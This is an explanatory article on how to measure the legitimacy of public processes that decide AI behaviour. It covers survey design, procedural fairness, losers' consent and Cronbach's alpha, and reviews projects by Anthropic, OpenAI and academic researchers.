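# Measuring the legitimacy of public processes that set AI values

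## What legitimacy means for processes that set an AI's values

A value-setting process is a procedure that collects public views in order to decide how an AI system should behave. It deals with questions that no technical test can settle, such as what a chatbot should say to a user who is considering an abortion, when it should refuse to write sexual content, and how it should handle a conspiracy theory. The AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI have run such processes, as have academic and non-profit researchers. Organisers often finish by asking participants whether the process was fair, whether they trust it, and whether they accept or support the result, then cite the answers as evidence of legitimacy. The strength of that evidence depends on what "legitimacy" means and whose approval the organisers measured.

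### From public views to model behaviour

A language model first learns from a very large body of text, and a second stage of training then shapes how it responds to people. Public views can enter this second stage as ranked answers or as written principles. With ranked answers, people compare several replies to the same prompt, the developer trains a "reward model" to predict their choices, and further training pushes the language model towards replies that the reward model scores highly. With written principles, a language model replaces the human raters and compares replies using a document that sets out the principles. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) describe both methods in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* and point out that the people who rank replies are in practice a small set of paid contractors, who follow instructions from an even smaller set of staff.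 A developer that wants public input can recruit members of the public to rank replies, or can draft the principles from what they say.

Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) state in *Claude's Constitution* that the document directly shapes the behaviour of Anthropic's model, Claude. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) cautions that training can lag behind the document and can teach behaviour that conflicts with it. Approval ratings for a set of principles therefore measure support for the intended behaviour, and people who endorse the principles may or may not like what the model does.

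Organisers gather the views themselves in four main ways:

- In online statement voting, participants write short statements about how the AI should behave and vote on one another's, and the organisers keep the statements with the broadest support. Anthropic used a platform of this type, Polis, to collect the principles for a publicly sourced constitution.
- In an AI-led interview, a chatbot questions each participant and follows up on the answers, which yields reasons and experiences as well as opinions. Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, ran 45-minute voice interviews this way and collected more than 90 of them in two days.
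- A deliberative poll brings together a mini-public, a small group that organisers usually choose by lot to resemble a population, to read briefing material, question experts and talk in small groups with a facilitator. Members answer the same questionnaire before and after, and the organisers treat the later answers as the public's informed view.
- In a ranking survey, participants put several candidate replies to a prompt in order of preference and often explain their choice. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes one with about 1,000 participants in 19 countries, who ranked four replies to each prompt.

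Hybrid processes are appearing too. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tests one in which an AI agent interviews each person and then argues on that person's behalf in a discussion with other agents.

A company might seek legitimacy for practical reasons. In *Public Constitutional AI*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2024) applies to AI the classic argument from political theory that where people do not believe power is rightful, their compliance is fragile and depends on surveillance and force. An AI company can't rely on force, and it can lose users or face new legislation. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) uses social media as a warning. The platforms let far more people publish, yet the public came to question why a handful of firms should set the rules for speech, and the firms faced the prospect of departing users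 and tighter regulation. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) describes a similar crisis of confidence around AI in the United States, where trust in both technology executives and the federal government is low, and recommends consulting the public to resolve it. OpenAI lists greater legitimacy among the key goals of its survey. A developer with these motives has reason to want high legitimacy ratings whether or not its process earned them.

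### Perceived and normative legitimacy

The sociologist Max Weber held that a regime is legitimate when the people who live under it have faith in its authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) contrasts this descriptive concept with a normative one, under which power is legitimate only if it meets some standard of justification. An authority can be effective, because people go along with it, and still lack the right to rule. A developer has effective authority over its chatbot's behaviour simply because it trains the chatbot.

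From here on, *perceived legitimacy* means people's belief that a process or its result deserves acceptance, as measured by what they say or do. *Normative legitimacy* is whether the process in fact has the right to decide, whatever people believe. Ratings measure only perceived legitimacy.

An experiment on the European Union's annual budget illustrates how a process could meet standards of legitimacy and still be seen as illegitimate. Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, had 572 people judge a budget process in which EU politicians decided, an AI system decided, or politicians chose among the system's suggestions. Respondents tended to see the AI system deciding alone as illegitimate. They conclude that citizens might reject even a transparent and fair system that made good decisions. This goes somewhat beyond the experiment, which compared who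 took the decision, but it is a real possibility.

The opposite gap, where perceived legitimacy is high but the process has a poor claim to decide anything, is more worrying for value-setting processes. Suppose a developer asks the public only about questions it doesn't mind losing on, or quietly drops the results it dislikes after the sessions. Participants who didn't know this could honestly report that the process was fair.

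The political theorist David Beetham offered a position between the two concepts. He objected to Weber that power is legitimate when one can justify it by the standards people hold, which is a different thing from people believing it legitimate. On this view an evaluator would find out what participants think a fair process requires, and then check the process against those requirements, including the stages that participants never saw. (The label is slippery: Abiri cites Beetham for a definition much nearer to Weber's, a widespread belief among those subject to power that its exercise is rightful.)

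Neither perceived nor normative legitimacy guarantees good rules. *Position* (2026), a paper on the values AI should conform to, separates the legitimacy of a process from the quality of its norms because majorities have endorsed discriminatory norms. Philosophers make a related distinction between legitimacy and justice, and John Rawls held that a political institution can be legitimate but unjust.

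### Input, throughput and output

Political scientists who study the European Union have named different grounds on which people can approve of a process. In 1999 Fritz Scharpf distinguished *input legitimacy*, which comes from citizens' participation and representation, from *output legitimacy*, which comes from how well the resulting laws solve problems. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added *throughput legitimacy* for what happens in between: whether decision-makers answer for what they do, whether citizens can get information about it, and whether organised groups can influence it. She matched input and output to Abraham Lincoln's "government by the people" and "for the people", and added "with the people" for throughput.

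Scholars first used these terms as standards for judging institutions. Starke and Lünich turned them into measures of public opinion, which is the more useful sense here. In this sense, legitimacy is the public's approval of a process, based on whom the organisers heard, how they ran it, and the quality of what it produced.

OpenAI's ranking survey offers an example of each. The company admitted only people who could read English, and acknowledges that this biased the selection. Objecting to the survey for that reason challenges its input legitimacy. Automated steps then helped turn the rankings into proposed changes to the Model Spec. OpenAI concedes that people may find such steps hard to interpret, and that a process with many of them may not be legitimate enough, which is a concern about throughput. The output is the changes the company adopted after internal review. A user could like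 or dislike those changes without knowing how they were made. OpenAI did not check the final proposals with the participants.

A high score on one ground of legitimacy cannot simply stand in for the others. Scholars often assume that input and output can compensate for each other, so that good results make up for low participation, or the reverse. *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* (Schmidt and Wood, 2019) argues that good throughput, meaning well-run procedures, does not make up for bad results or low participation, but that bad procedures can cast doubt on both. This is a claim about what ought to count, and a survey might find that the public is more forgiving. The most common AI rating is the share of participants who call a process fair. By Schmidt and Wood's standard, a high share would not make up for an unrepresentative sample or useless rules.

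In practice, people can also rate a process differently on each ground of legitimacy. In the EU budget experiment, respondents rated the politicians' existing procedure as the most democratic. But they saw no difference in the decision-making process or its results between that procedure and a mixed one, in which politicians chose among an AI system's suggestions. An overall score would have hidden that respondents objected to the mixed procedure only on input.

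### Fair procedures, welcome outcomes and losers' consent

Psychologists study legitimacy from the perspective of the people who experience a decision. Tom Tyler argues for this approach to police and courts. His *Procedural Justice, Legitimacy, and the Effective Rule of Law* (2003) compares the power to compel obedience with a "process-based approach", in which obedience depends largely on how people judge the authorities' conduct. *Procedural fairness* is a person's judgement of whether a procedure was fair. Tyler, in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, divides it into the fairness of decision-making, which covers voice and neutrality, and the fairness of personal treatment, which covers trust and respect.

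In an AI project, voice might mean that participants can add their own statements as well as vote on other people's. Neutrality might mean that moderators delete statements from both sides of a dispute by the same rule. An AI interviewer that cuts people off fails to show respect, even if the project later uses their answers faithfully. Procedural fairness overlaps with throughput legitimacy but is more personal, since participants can feel well treated even if they can't see the later stages of the process. Some AI projects borrow questionnaires from this research. For instance, Anthis and colleagues asked participants whether a process "upheld ethical and moral standards", wording that comes from a standard scale of procedural justice in organisations.

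*Outcome favourability* is how closely a decision matches what the person rating it wanted. If a participant wanted a chatbot to decline to give medical advice and the process produces that rule, they have a reason to call the process fair regardless of how it was run. In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016) argue that outcome favourability is the main influence on whether people accept decisions in democratic politics, and that governments can gain little acceptance by adjusting procedures. If the same holds for AI, a process that keeps only the statements nearly everyone supports will score well almost automatically, because few people will dislike the result.

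*Losers' consent* is the acceptance of a decision as fair by people who wanted a different one. It is a harder test of a procedure than approval from people who got what they wanted, because the losers have no reason to be generous about the outcome. For example, a participant gives losers' consent if they wanted the chatbot to refuse all requests for erotic fiction, lost the vote, and still call the decision fair. Fulay and colleagues designed their experiment around this test, so every participant faced decisions, on subjects such as the minimum wage and hiring, that went against their stated preference.

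The researchers disagree about what produces such consent. Fulay and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, argue that it depends more on a fair procedure than on the outcome. Esaiasson and colleagues argue nearly the opposite, but they were writing about the policy decisions of democratic governments, where people often have a good deal at stake. People may have weaker opinions about a chatbot's default behaviour, in which case procedure might matter more, though this is a guess.

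### Four questions that one percentage can blur

Klingefjord and colleagues had a chatbot interview 500 Americans about their values and then asked the participants which values were wiser in a given situation. About 89% thought the resulting map of values fair, even if their own value had not come out on top. If all 500 answered, that is some 445 people. The paper's definition of legitimacy is much wider: the people whom a model affects should recognise and endorse the values behind it. Between the 445 and everyone whom a widely used model affects lie several distinct questions, which the following sections take in this order:

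1. Did the people who took part approve?
2. Would other people have approved if they had taken part?
3. Does the wider public, meaning everyone the decision affects who did not take part, approve as outsiders?
4. Would people in another country approve?

Only the participants' own approval can be measured directly at the end of a session. Even that result depends on how the question is worded and how many participants got what they wanted.

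Applying the results of a public process to people who didn't take part requires estimating how they would have answered. People who accept an invitation to spend an hour discussing AI may be more curious about the technology, or more trusting of the organiser, than those who ignore it. Researchers can correct part of this difference by weighting, which counts some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population on known features such as age and education. But a sample that matches on all of these features can still consist of people who enjoy this kind of exercise.

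Outsiders have had no voice in the process and learned nothing from it, and most will know of it only from a news report, if at all. They may judge it by whether they trust the company, or by whether people like themselves took part. The same person might rate the process highly after taking part but reject its result if she had only read about it. These responses would be consistent, because she would be judging different things. A developer that wants to avoid a public backlash needs to know what outsiders think, which participants' ratings do not measure.

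Approval in one country is weak evidence of approval in another. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), which describes training a model on principles from a representative sample of US adults, calls for defining the relevant public explicitly, so that nobody mistakes one public's values for universal ones. Recruiting participants abroad solves only part of the problem. A question about fairness may change meaning in translation, and respondents who distrust the authorities may give a safe answer instead of their real opinion. The procedure may also work differently in a political system where people are not used to disagreeing openly with an organiser.

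## Writing the questions that measure legitimacy

Anyone measuring perceived legitimacy has to decide what people will rate and on which grounds, how to word the questions, what scale to use, when to ask, and what to compare the answers with. Each decision can change the headline percentage even if the public process stays the same.

### Choosing what people rate

Participants in a value-setting process can judge the organiser, the procedure, the result (usually a list of principles or a set of changes to a document such as the Model Spec), or the model that the developer then trains. Someone might distrust the company, enjoy the discussion, dislike half of the principles and find the finished chatbot pleasant. Each questionnaire item (a single question or statement) should therefore cover only one of the four. A participant who agrees with only half of "The process was fair and I support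 the principles" cannot answer it honestly.

In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), all participants rated an algorithm, and some first rated how fair they found the area of decision-making in which it would operate. An evaluator could similarly ask people to rate the company and the procedure separately, because a low score for the procedure means something different if the same people already had a low opinion of the company.

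The trained model is the hardest of these objects to rate because it usually doesn't exist yet when participants fill in the questionnaire. *From tools to thieves* (2025), a survey of how the public sees AI, has items that an evaluator could adapt. Some separately measure trust in AI's ability ("I believe that AI will produce output that is accurate"), benevolence and integrity. Others measure people's willingness to rely on AI's information or share their feelings with it. All of them concern AI in general, so the evaluator would have to reword them to name the model, and respondents would need to use it before answering.

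### Separate scales for input, throughput and output

The EU budget experiment by Starke and Lünich is a good model for a questionnaire that keeps the grounds of legitimacy separate. *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union* (2020) gives the full design. Each respondent read a text of about 250 words on how the EU sets its annual budget, with the same pie chart of the spending. Only the closing paragraph varied, describing one of three ways to make the decision: politicians decided (182 people), an AI system decided (204), or politicians debated and adopted an AI system's proposal (186). Two check questions confirmed that respondents had noticed the difference.

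Respondents then rated a series of statements from 1 (do not agree) to 5 (agree), with a "don't know" option:

- For input, they rated whether all citizens had the opportunity to participate, whether "people like me" could voice their opinions, and whether people like them could influence the process.
- For throughput, they rated whether the process was fair, satisfactory and appropriate.
- Output had two parts. Respondents rated whether the process could achieve four goals named in the text, such as better environmental protection, and then whether they accepted the decision, agreed with it and found it satisfying.

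The average scores were:

| | Politicians decide | AI system decides | Politicians adopt AI proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1.90 | 1.45 | 1.66 |
| Throughput | 2.92 | 2.55 | 2.84 |
| Output: achieving goals | 3.37 | 3.18 | 3.31 |
| Output: accepting the decision | 3.15 | 2.67 | 3.12 |

The AI system scored significantly below the politicians in every row, though the differences were small to moderate, and the mixed procedure fell short of the politicians only on input. (The paper's text reports two of its throughput hypotheses the wrong way round, so anyone citing it should go by the numbers.)

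These scores are evidence of what interested Germans thought in 2019, but they are a poor guide to what people think of AI now. Starke and Lünich emailed 3,000 members of a German panel of unpaid volunteers, and 612 finished the questionnaire. They removed 14 who failed an attention check and 26 who answered too quickly, leaving 572. About 59% had a tertiary education, and the panel does not represent the German population. The respondents answered in April 2019, more than three years before the release of ChatGPT.

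An evaluator copying this questionnaire should note that its respondents judged a description of a process they took no part in, whereas participants in a value-setting process would be judging their own experience. Respondents in all three groups saw the same budget, but acceptance of "the decision" was about half a point lower when an AI system had made it. Their opinion of the procedure affected their rating of the result, so a high rating for a set of principles does not show that the principles are good.

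Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis?*, reused the scales with 1,205 Germans in the summer of 2022. The decision was where to put wind turbines. Either a citizens' council or an AI system proposed the sites, and a regional authority then approved them. The AI version again scored slightly lower on input, with no detectable difference on throughput or output. The researchers concede that their input and throughput scales are narrow. The input items leave out whether the people consulted were representative, and the throughput items leave out transparency. Both matter a great deal in AI projects, where a company picks the sample and automated steps process the answers, so an evaluator should add items on each.

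### Sample items and what they miss

Items for a value-setting process might look like this:

| Concept | Sample item | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | "The procedure for choosing the principles was fair." | Stages that participants never saw, such as the company's internal review |
| Voice | "People like me could influence the principles." | Whether the organisers used what people said |
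| Trust | "I trust the company to train the chatbot on the principles we chose." | Whether the process earned the trust or the participant arrived with it |
| Understanding | "I understand how the organisers turned our votes into principles." | Whether the participant's understanding is correct |
| Endorsement | "I support training the chatbot on these principles." | Whether the support comes from the procedure or from liking the principles |
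| Willingness to abide | "I would accept the chatbot following a principle I voted against." | What the participant would do if acceptance had a cost |

The experiment by Fulay and colleagues, in which every decision went against the participant, shows why these concepts need separate items. Participants who had talked to the AI interviewer felt about half a standard deviation more heard, but the interview had no significant effect on their trust. Feeling heard can also be hard to separate from getting the decision one wanted. One participant told the researchers afterwards that when a decision went their way "they must have listened", and that otherwise they wouldn't feel heard.

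Self-reported understanding is an even weaker measure. The people the AI interviewed also reported learning more about the topic, although it only asked for their views and gave them no information. The researchers suggest that reflecting on one's beliefs may feel like learning. A factual question would help, since participants who understand the process should be able to say whether the company could change the principles after the vote.

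Endorsement depends heavily on whether people like the outcome. In the wind turbine study, people's existing attitude to wind power predicted whether they accepted the decision, with a standardised coefficient of 0.63 (0 would mean no association). The coefficient was 0.41 for the throughput items and 0.13 for the input items. Even ratings of "fair" and "appropriate" therefore partly reflected whether people liked wind turbines. An evaluator can allow for this by recording, before the result comes out, what each participant wants.

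*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) criticises existing systems for conflating endorsement with legitimacy. It proposes measuring endorsement through participants' ratings and choices between pairs of statements, legitimacy through a procedural justice scale, and content quality through outside raters. The evaluation is only planned and has no results yet, but separating these measures is sensible.

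Willingness to abide by a result is a measure that comes from law, where citizens can obey or break the rules, and it needs some adapting for chatbots. A chatbot's user has very little to obey, since the developer has to follow the principles. The nearest equivalents for a user are to keep using the chatbot, to refrain from tricking it into breaking its rules, and to stop campaigning against a rule after losing the vote. An evaluator will learn more from items that name one of these actions than from a general promise to "respect the outcome".

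### Why several items, and what Cronbach's alpha shows

Participants can interpret the same word differently. Some read "satisfactory" as praise, while others take it to mean barely good enough. Averaging several questions about the same concept makes the score depend less on the wording of any one of them, so Fulay and colleagues wrote several for each concept. Before combining the answers, they put them on a common scale, with the average across all participants set to zero. The resulting scores work well for comparing groups, but a reader can't tell from them whether anyone trusted the process very much.

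Researchers usually check that the items belong together with Cronbach's alpha:

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_T^2}\right)$$

Here *k* is the number of items, σᵢ² is the variance of the answers to item *i*, and σ_T² is the variance of respondents' total scores. If answers to different items are unrelated, the variance of the totals equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. If people who score high on one item tend to score high on the others, the totals spread out more and alpha rises towards 1. Suppose a scale has three items, each with a variance of 1, and each pair has a covariance of 0.5. The totals then have a variance of 3 + 6 × 0.5 = 6, and alpha is 1.5 × (1 − 3/6) = 0.75. Many researchers treat 0.7 as acceptable. Starke and Lünich's scales reached 0.772 for input, 0.881 for throughput and 0.875 for accepting the decision.

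A high alpha does not prove that the items measure a single thing, because alpha also rises with the number of items. For example, Lünich and colleagues measured attitudes to wind power with eight items and got an alpha of 0.68, which they called satisfactory. But the average variance extracted, which is the share of the variation in the answers that one common factor explains, was only 0.22, below the usual minimum of 0.5. Cutting the scale to three items lowered alpha to 0.64 but raised the variance extracted to 0.37. If the items have equal variances, those alphas mean that the average correlation between items rose from about 0.21 to about 0.37.

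A high alpha also does not prove that the scale measures the right thing. In the wind turbine study, the items on accepting, agreeing with and being satisfied by the decision had an alpha of 0.947. But averaging "I accept the decision" and "I agree with the decision" hides losers' consent, which means accepting a decision one disagrees with. An evaluator who cares about losers' consent should report the two items separately.

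Dropping items to make a scale more consistent can also narrow what it measures. Starke and Lünich planned six throughput items but dropped "just", "reliable" and "trustworthy" because their statistical model fitted better with the other three. Those three may be more consistent with each other, but a developer would probably want to know whether people found its process trustworthy.

Alpha also isn't suitable for questions that measure separate things. A process can achieve one of the EU's four budget goals and fail at the rest, so Starke and Lünich averaged the items on those goals without expecting the answers to agree. A checklist of practical problems is similar, because participants who found the instructions confusing may not have been short of time.

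### Established scales and items written for one project

An evaluator can borrow a procedural justice scale or write new items. Anthis and colleagues drew on a scale that the organisational psychologist Jason Colquitt published in 2001. Its procedural items cover whether people could express their views, influence the outcome and appeal against it, and whether the procedure was consistent, unbiased, accurately informed and ethical. Borrowing a scale gives the evaluator wording that other researchers have already tested and makes scores easier to compare across studies. For example, the wind turbine study used nearly the same items as the EU budget experiment, so it could show that the lower rating for AI on input, and the lack of a difference on throughput, held for a second topic and a different sample.

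The drawback of Colquitt's items is that they suit people who receive a personal outcome, such as an employee waiting for a pay decision. A participant in a value-setting process instead receives a list of principles for a chatbot that millions of others will use, and usually has no way to appeal. Low scores on the appeal item would be informative if the company could offer appeals, but otherwise many participants will guess or choose the middle of the scale.

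Items written for one project can cover what a general scale leaves out, such as whether an AI summary kept a participant's meaning. The Meaning Alignment Institute, whose *OpenAI x DFT* is an early report on the OpenAI-funded trial by Klingefjord and colleagues, has a list of such items. The list is Joe Edelman's first draft of questions for evaluating democratic processes that produce fine-tuned models or policies for fine-tuning them. The questions on satisfaction include whether participants lost motivation, became confused, made mistakes or would recommend the process. Those on accessibility include whether the process disregards minority views that matter greatly to the minority. The first question on legitimacy is whether "the right group of participants was gathered".

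Edelman leaves turning these into survey questions and overall scores for later, and they do need work. A participant can report being confused, but can't know whether the process works across cultures and income levels, which requires data on many participants. "Did you drop-off?" is better answered from the organiser's records than in a final survey, since the people who dropped out won't be there to take it.

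The safest course is to use an established scale with its wording unchanged, add a few items specific to the project, and report the two sets separately. If an evaluator rewrites half of a standard scale, the old evidence for its reliability no longer applies, and translation adds further risks. Starke and Lünich adapted most of their items from earlier studies and pretested them with 321 people. The item on whether people like the respondent could voice their opinions still worked differently across the three groups, so they had to adjust their analysis.

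### The scale, the moment and the comparison

The choice of scale affects how many people appear to agree. A five-point scale lets undecided participants choose the midpoint, 3. Fulay and colleagues had participants vote on policies using a six-point scale with no midpoint, to make them commit to a side. This may suit a vote, but on a legitimacy item it would force people with no real opinion to agree or disagree. So 70% agreement on a six-point scale is not comparable with 70% agreement on a five-point scale.

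The ends of the scale matter too. *Laypeople's Attitudes* measured trust from 0 ("No trust at all") to 6 ("Extreme trust") and support from −3 ("Strongly oppose") to 3 ("Strongly support"). The support scale distinguishes opposition from neutrality, but on the trust scale, a person who thinks the company is lying and a person who has never thought about it might both choose 0. A "don't know" option helps to separate them.

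When to ask a question depends on what it measures. If participants rate the procedure before they learn the result, winning or losing can't affect their answers. Questions about endorsement and losers' consent have to wait until the result is out. Fulay and colleagues put theirs on the page that announced the decision and in a survey straight afterwards. Trust in the company has to be measured at the start as well, or nobody can tell whether the process changed it. Asking people at the end whether they have changed is a poor substitute, because their reports can be wrong. In Fulay and colleagues' experiment, participants who explored other people's views tended to report that their own position had shifted, but their answers before and after showed no meaningful change. A follow-up survey after the company has released the model would identify participants who feel that the company ignored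 the principles.

A rating also needs a comparison, because nobody knows what a fair process should score. In the EU budget experiment, each respondent saw one procedure, and the researchers compared groups. Anthis and colleagues instead had each of their 746 participants go through three: joining a discussion with AI agents in person, sending an agent to speak for them, and giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone. Rating all three gives people a concrete basis for comparison and requires fewer participants, though seeing the alternatives may exaggerate the differences. If the single AI scores lowest and direct discussion highest, the researchers can also report how much of that gap sending an agent closes.

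Comparing separate groups takes large samples. Zaghouani calculates that 64 people per group give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. Many real differences are smaller. The gap on input between the politicians and the mixed procedure was about a quarter of a standard deviation, and by the same calculation, an 80% chance of detecting it would take about 230 people per group.

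The result can depend on the choice of baseline. Lünich and colleagues compared their AI system with a citizens' council, which German planning does not routinely use, and they note that the gap in input legitimacy might have been smaller if they had used the ordinary procedure instead. At most AI companies, staff ordinarily write the rules. If a public process scores higher than this baseline, that is a useful finding even if its absolute score is modest.

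The task must also leave room for participants to be dissatisfied. When Anthis and colleagues tested their system on simulated people, the AI agents drafted general policy statements and agreed at the earliest possible point in every discussion. The researchers switched to a task of dividing a fixed budget among four priorities, where more money for one means less for another. Real participants may be harder to please, but they will probably also readily approve a vaguely worded principle.

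### Measuring what people do

Ratings take little effort to give, so some evidence should come from participants' behaviour. The simplest measure is whether people return when the organiser invites them to a second round. An unpaid invitation would be a better test than a paid one. Fulay and colleagues required some participants to agree in advance to come back a week later and paid $10 an hour, and under such terms a high return rate would mostly reflect the pay and the prior agreement.

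An organiser can give participants a link to pass on and count how many do, which is stronger evidence than a "yes" to "Would you recommend this process?". Software can also record how much effort people make. In the same experiment, participants had to open three profiles of people with different views and opened 4.04 on average, so most of what they read was compulsory. Zaghouani proposes counting how often participants challenge the way a summary represents them, and checking whether some groups do so more than others. A low count could mean that participants feel fairly represented or that they see no point in complaining.

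The most demanding measure is whether people accept a result that leaves them worse off. In German surveys that Lünich and colleagues cite, about 50% of people accept onshore wind farms in general, but only 35% accept one within 500 metres of their home. Both figures are only survey answers, but the second question makes respondents consider how a wind farm would affect them. An AI company could go further and offer participants a free month with either a chatbot that follows the group's principles or the standard version. It could then count how many of those who lost the vote choose the group's version. Some would choose it out of curiosity, so the company would also need to see which version they kept using.

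### Reporting the answers

Suppose three processes each have 100 participants, who rate the statement "The process was fair" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In processes A and B, 80 people choose 4. The other 20 choose 3 in process A and 1 in process B. In process C, 40 people choose 4 and 60 choose 3.

| | Agree (4 or 5) | Disagree (1 or 2) | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
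| Process A | 80% | 0% | 3.8 | 0.4 |
| Process B | 80% | 20% | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| Process C | 40% | 0% | 3.4 | 0.5 |

"80% agree" is an accurate summary of both A and B, although a fifth of the people in B thought the process thoroughly unfair and nobody in A did. The mean distinguishes A from B but not B from C, where most people were neutral and nobody objected. The standard deviation differs for all three, but few readers can picture the answers from it. The number of people who chose each answer shows the pattern directly and fits on one line of a report.

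It also matters who the 20 dissenters in process B are. If they are scattered across the sample, they may just be hard to please. If nearly all of them are religious conservatives, or were on the losing side of the same vote, the process has a problem that the overall score doesn't show. Zaghouani therefore recommends breaking legitimacy scores down by demographic group and political identity. This requires enough people in each group to make the comparison worthwhile.

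Finally, a percentage should be reported with its denominator. If 100 people start a process, 80 reach the last page and 64 of those call it fair, the organiser can report 80% of those who finished or 64% of those who started. If the other 16 finishers answer "don't know" and the organiser excludes them, the figure would rise to 100%.

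## What AI projects have measured so far

Organisers of value-setting processes have collected a lot of data on how people want AI to behave, but much less on what people think of the processes. Anthropic and OpenAI mainly reported how much participants agreed on the content of the rules. Other projects asked people to rate the process, but each wrote its own questions, so nobody can rank the processes by their scores. Apart from OpenAI's two studies, every project below dates from before 2025. The results of these earlier projects are outdated because participants had chatbots of GPT-4's generation or earlier in mind, but the questions they answered are still instructive.

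### Agreement on how the AI should behave

In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked Americans to write rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* describes the 1,002 participants as representative of US adults in age, gender, income and geography. However, the researchers used two screening questions to admit only people who had talked about generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months. They added this filter because pilot runs without it attracted more spam. They expected little bias, since 58% of Americans had already heard of ChatGPT. But discussing AI and reading about it takes much more interest than having heard of one product, so the sample probably leaned towards people interested in the technology.

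Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. The researchers supplied the first 21, and participants could add their own after 30 votes. They cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each, and submitted 1,127 statements. The researchers kept 275 after removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that training on principles couldn't satisfy, such as "The AI should report illegal activity".

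To choose among these, the researchers used *group-aware consensus*, a score that favours statements with support in every camp. Polis sorts participants into groups according to how they vote, and the score for a statement *s* is

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g \in G} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

where *G* is the set of groups and *P*(agree | *g*, *s*) is the estimated probability that a random member of group *g* agrees with the statement. In this process there were two groups, and the larger had about two thirds of the participants. If everyone in the larger group and 55% of the smaller one agree with a statement, its overall support is about 85%, but its score is only 1 × 0.55 = 0.55. A statement with 85% support in each group has the same overall support and scores 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72.

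The researchers counted 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution and selected public statements, highest-scoring first, until they also had 95 ideas. This put the cut-off score at 0.723, which a statement gets when about 85% of each group supports it. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

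The paper reports no participant ratings of fairness, trust or acceptance, although the web page had an optional feedback form. The researchers instead cite the low level of disagreement as evidence that the public would accept the principles. They measured disagreement on each statement as 1 minus the gap between the share of participants who agreed and the share who disagreed. The median was 0.25, which is what a statement gets if 85% agree and 10% disagree.

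Widespread agreement is a reason to expect few complaints about the principles, but it is weak evidence of legitimacy. Some principles, such as "Choose the response that has the most good qualities", are so vague that hardly anyone could object to them. Participants also voted on one statement at a time, so their votes would not show whether they objected to the cut-off, the merging or the finished list.

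The researchers then trained a model on the public's principles. Paid raters compared it with a model trained on Anthropic's own constitution and found no significant difference in helpfulness. These raters came from a separate pool of workers, so their judgements don't show whether the people who wrote the principles liked the resulting model.

In OpenAI's 2025 survey, each participant ranked four replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts on contested subjects. GPT-5 Thinking, one of the company's reasoning models, then ranked the same replies by how well they followed the Model Spec. On average, participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time.

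How impressive this is depends on what counts as agreement, which the announcement does not define. There are three plausible measures, each with its own chance level:

| Measure of agreement | What random ranking would score |
|---|---|
| Share of pairs of replies that the person and the model put in the same order | 50% |
| Share of prompts where both put the same reply first | 25% |
| Share of prompts where both put all four replies in the same order | 1 in 24, or about 4% |

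The first is the most likely, because OpenAI used it in a follow-up study and gave 50% as the chance level. Four replies make six pairs, so 80% would mean agreeing on about five of them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the result would be (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Perfect agreement is also impossible whenever participants disagree with one another. If they split 70 to 30 over which of two replies is better, no ranking can match more than 70% of them on that pair.

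The figure is closer to a measure of outcome favourability than of legitimacy, since it reflects how well the behaviour that the Model Spec calls for matches what participants wanted. Participants reviewed the replies without reading the Model Spec, and the figure does not include any judgement of whether OpenAI should be writing it or whether the survey was a fair way to revise it. Someone who thinks no company should decide these things could still rank every reply in line with the Model Spec, so even a perfect score would not be a rating of legitimacy.

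It's an imperfect measure of that too. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-5 Thinking had already been trained on human preference data, which probably affects how it interprets the Model Spec. So the model might rank replies much as people do even without the Model Spec. Having it rank the same replies without the Model Spec would show how much of the 80% the Model Spec accounts for.

The average also hides where the disagreements were. Agreement was high on expressing uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. The gaps were in political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Those are the subjects on which people are most likely to ask who gave the company the right to decide. (OpenAI revised some parts of the Model Spec in response to the disagreements and left others alone.)

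The follow-up study, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), used the same survey to find out why people preferred one reply to another. After ranking the replies to a prompt, participants rated six criteria for a good reply from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could write and rate criteria of their own. The researchers turned the criteria into a scoring guide for each of 986 prompts. They then tested the guides on 140 of the prompts with 982 people, 685 of whom had taken part in the original survey. For each prompt, people ranked the reply that had come top in the original survey alongside two new versions of it.

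Participants preferred the higher-scoring of two replies a little over 60% of the time. After the researchers combined everyone's rankings into a single order for each prompt, the scores matched that order on about 75% of pairs. The scores and replies were the same, but combining the rankings removed much of the disagreement between individuals. Anyone who cites an agreement figure should therefore say whether it refers to individual people or to the crowd as a whole.

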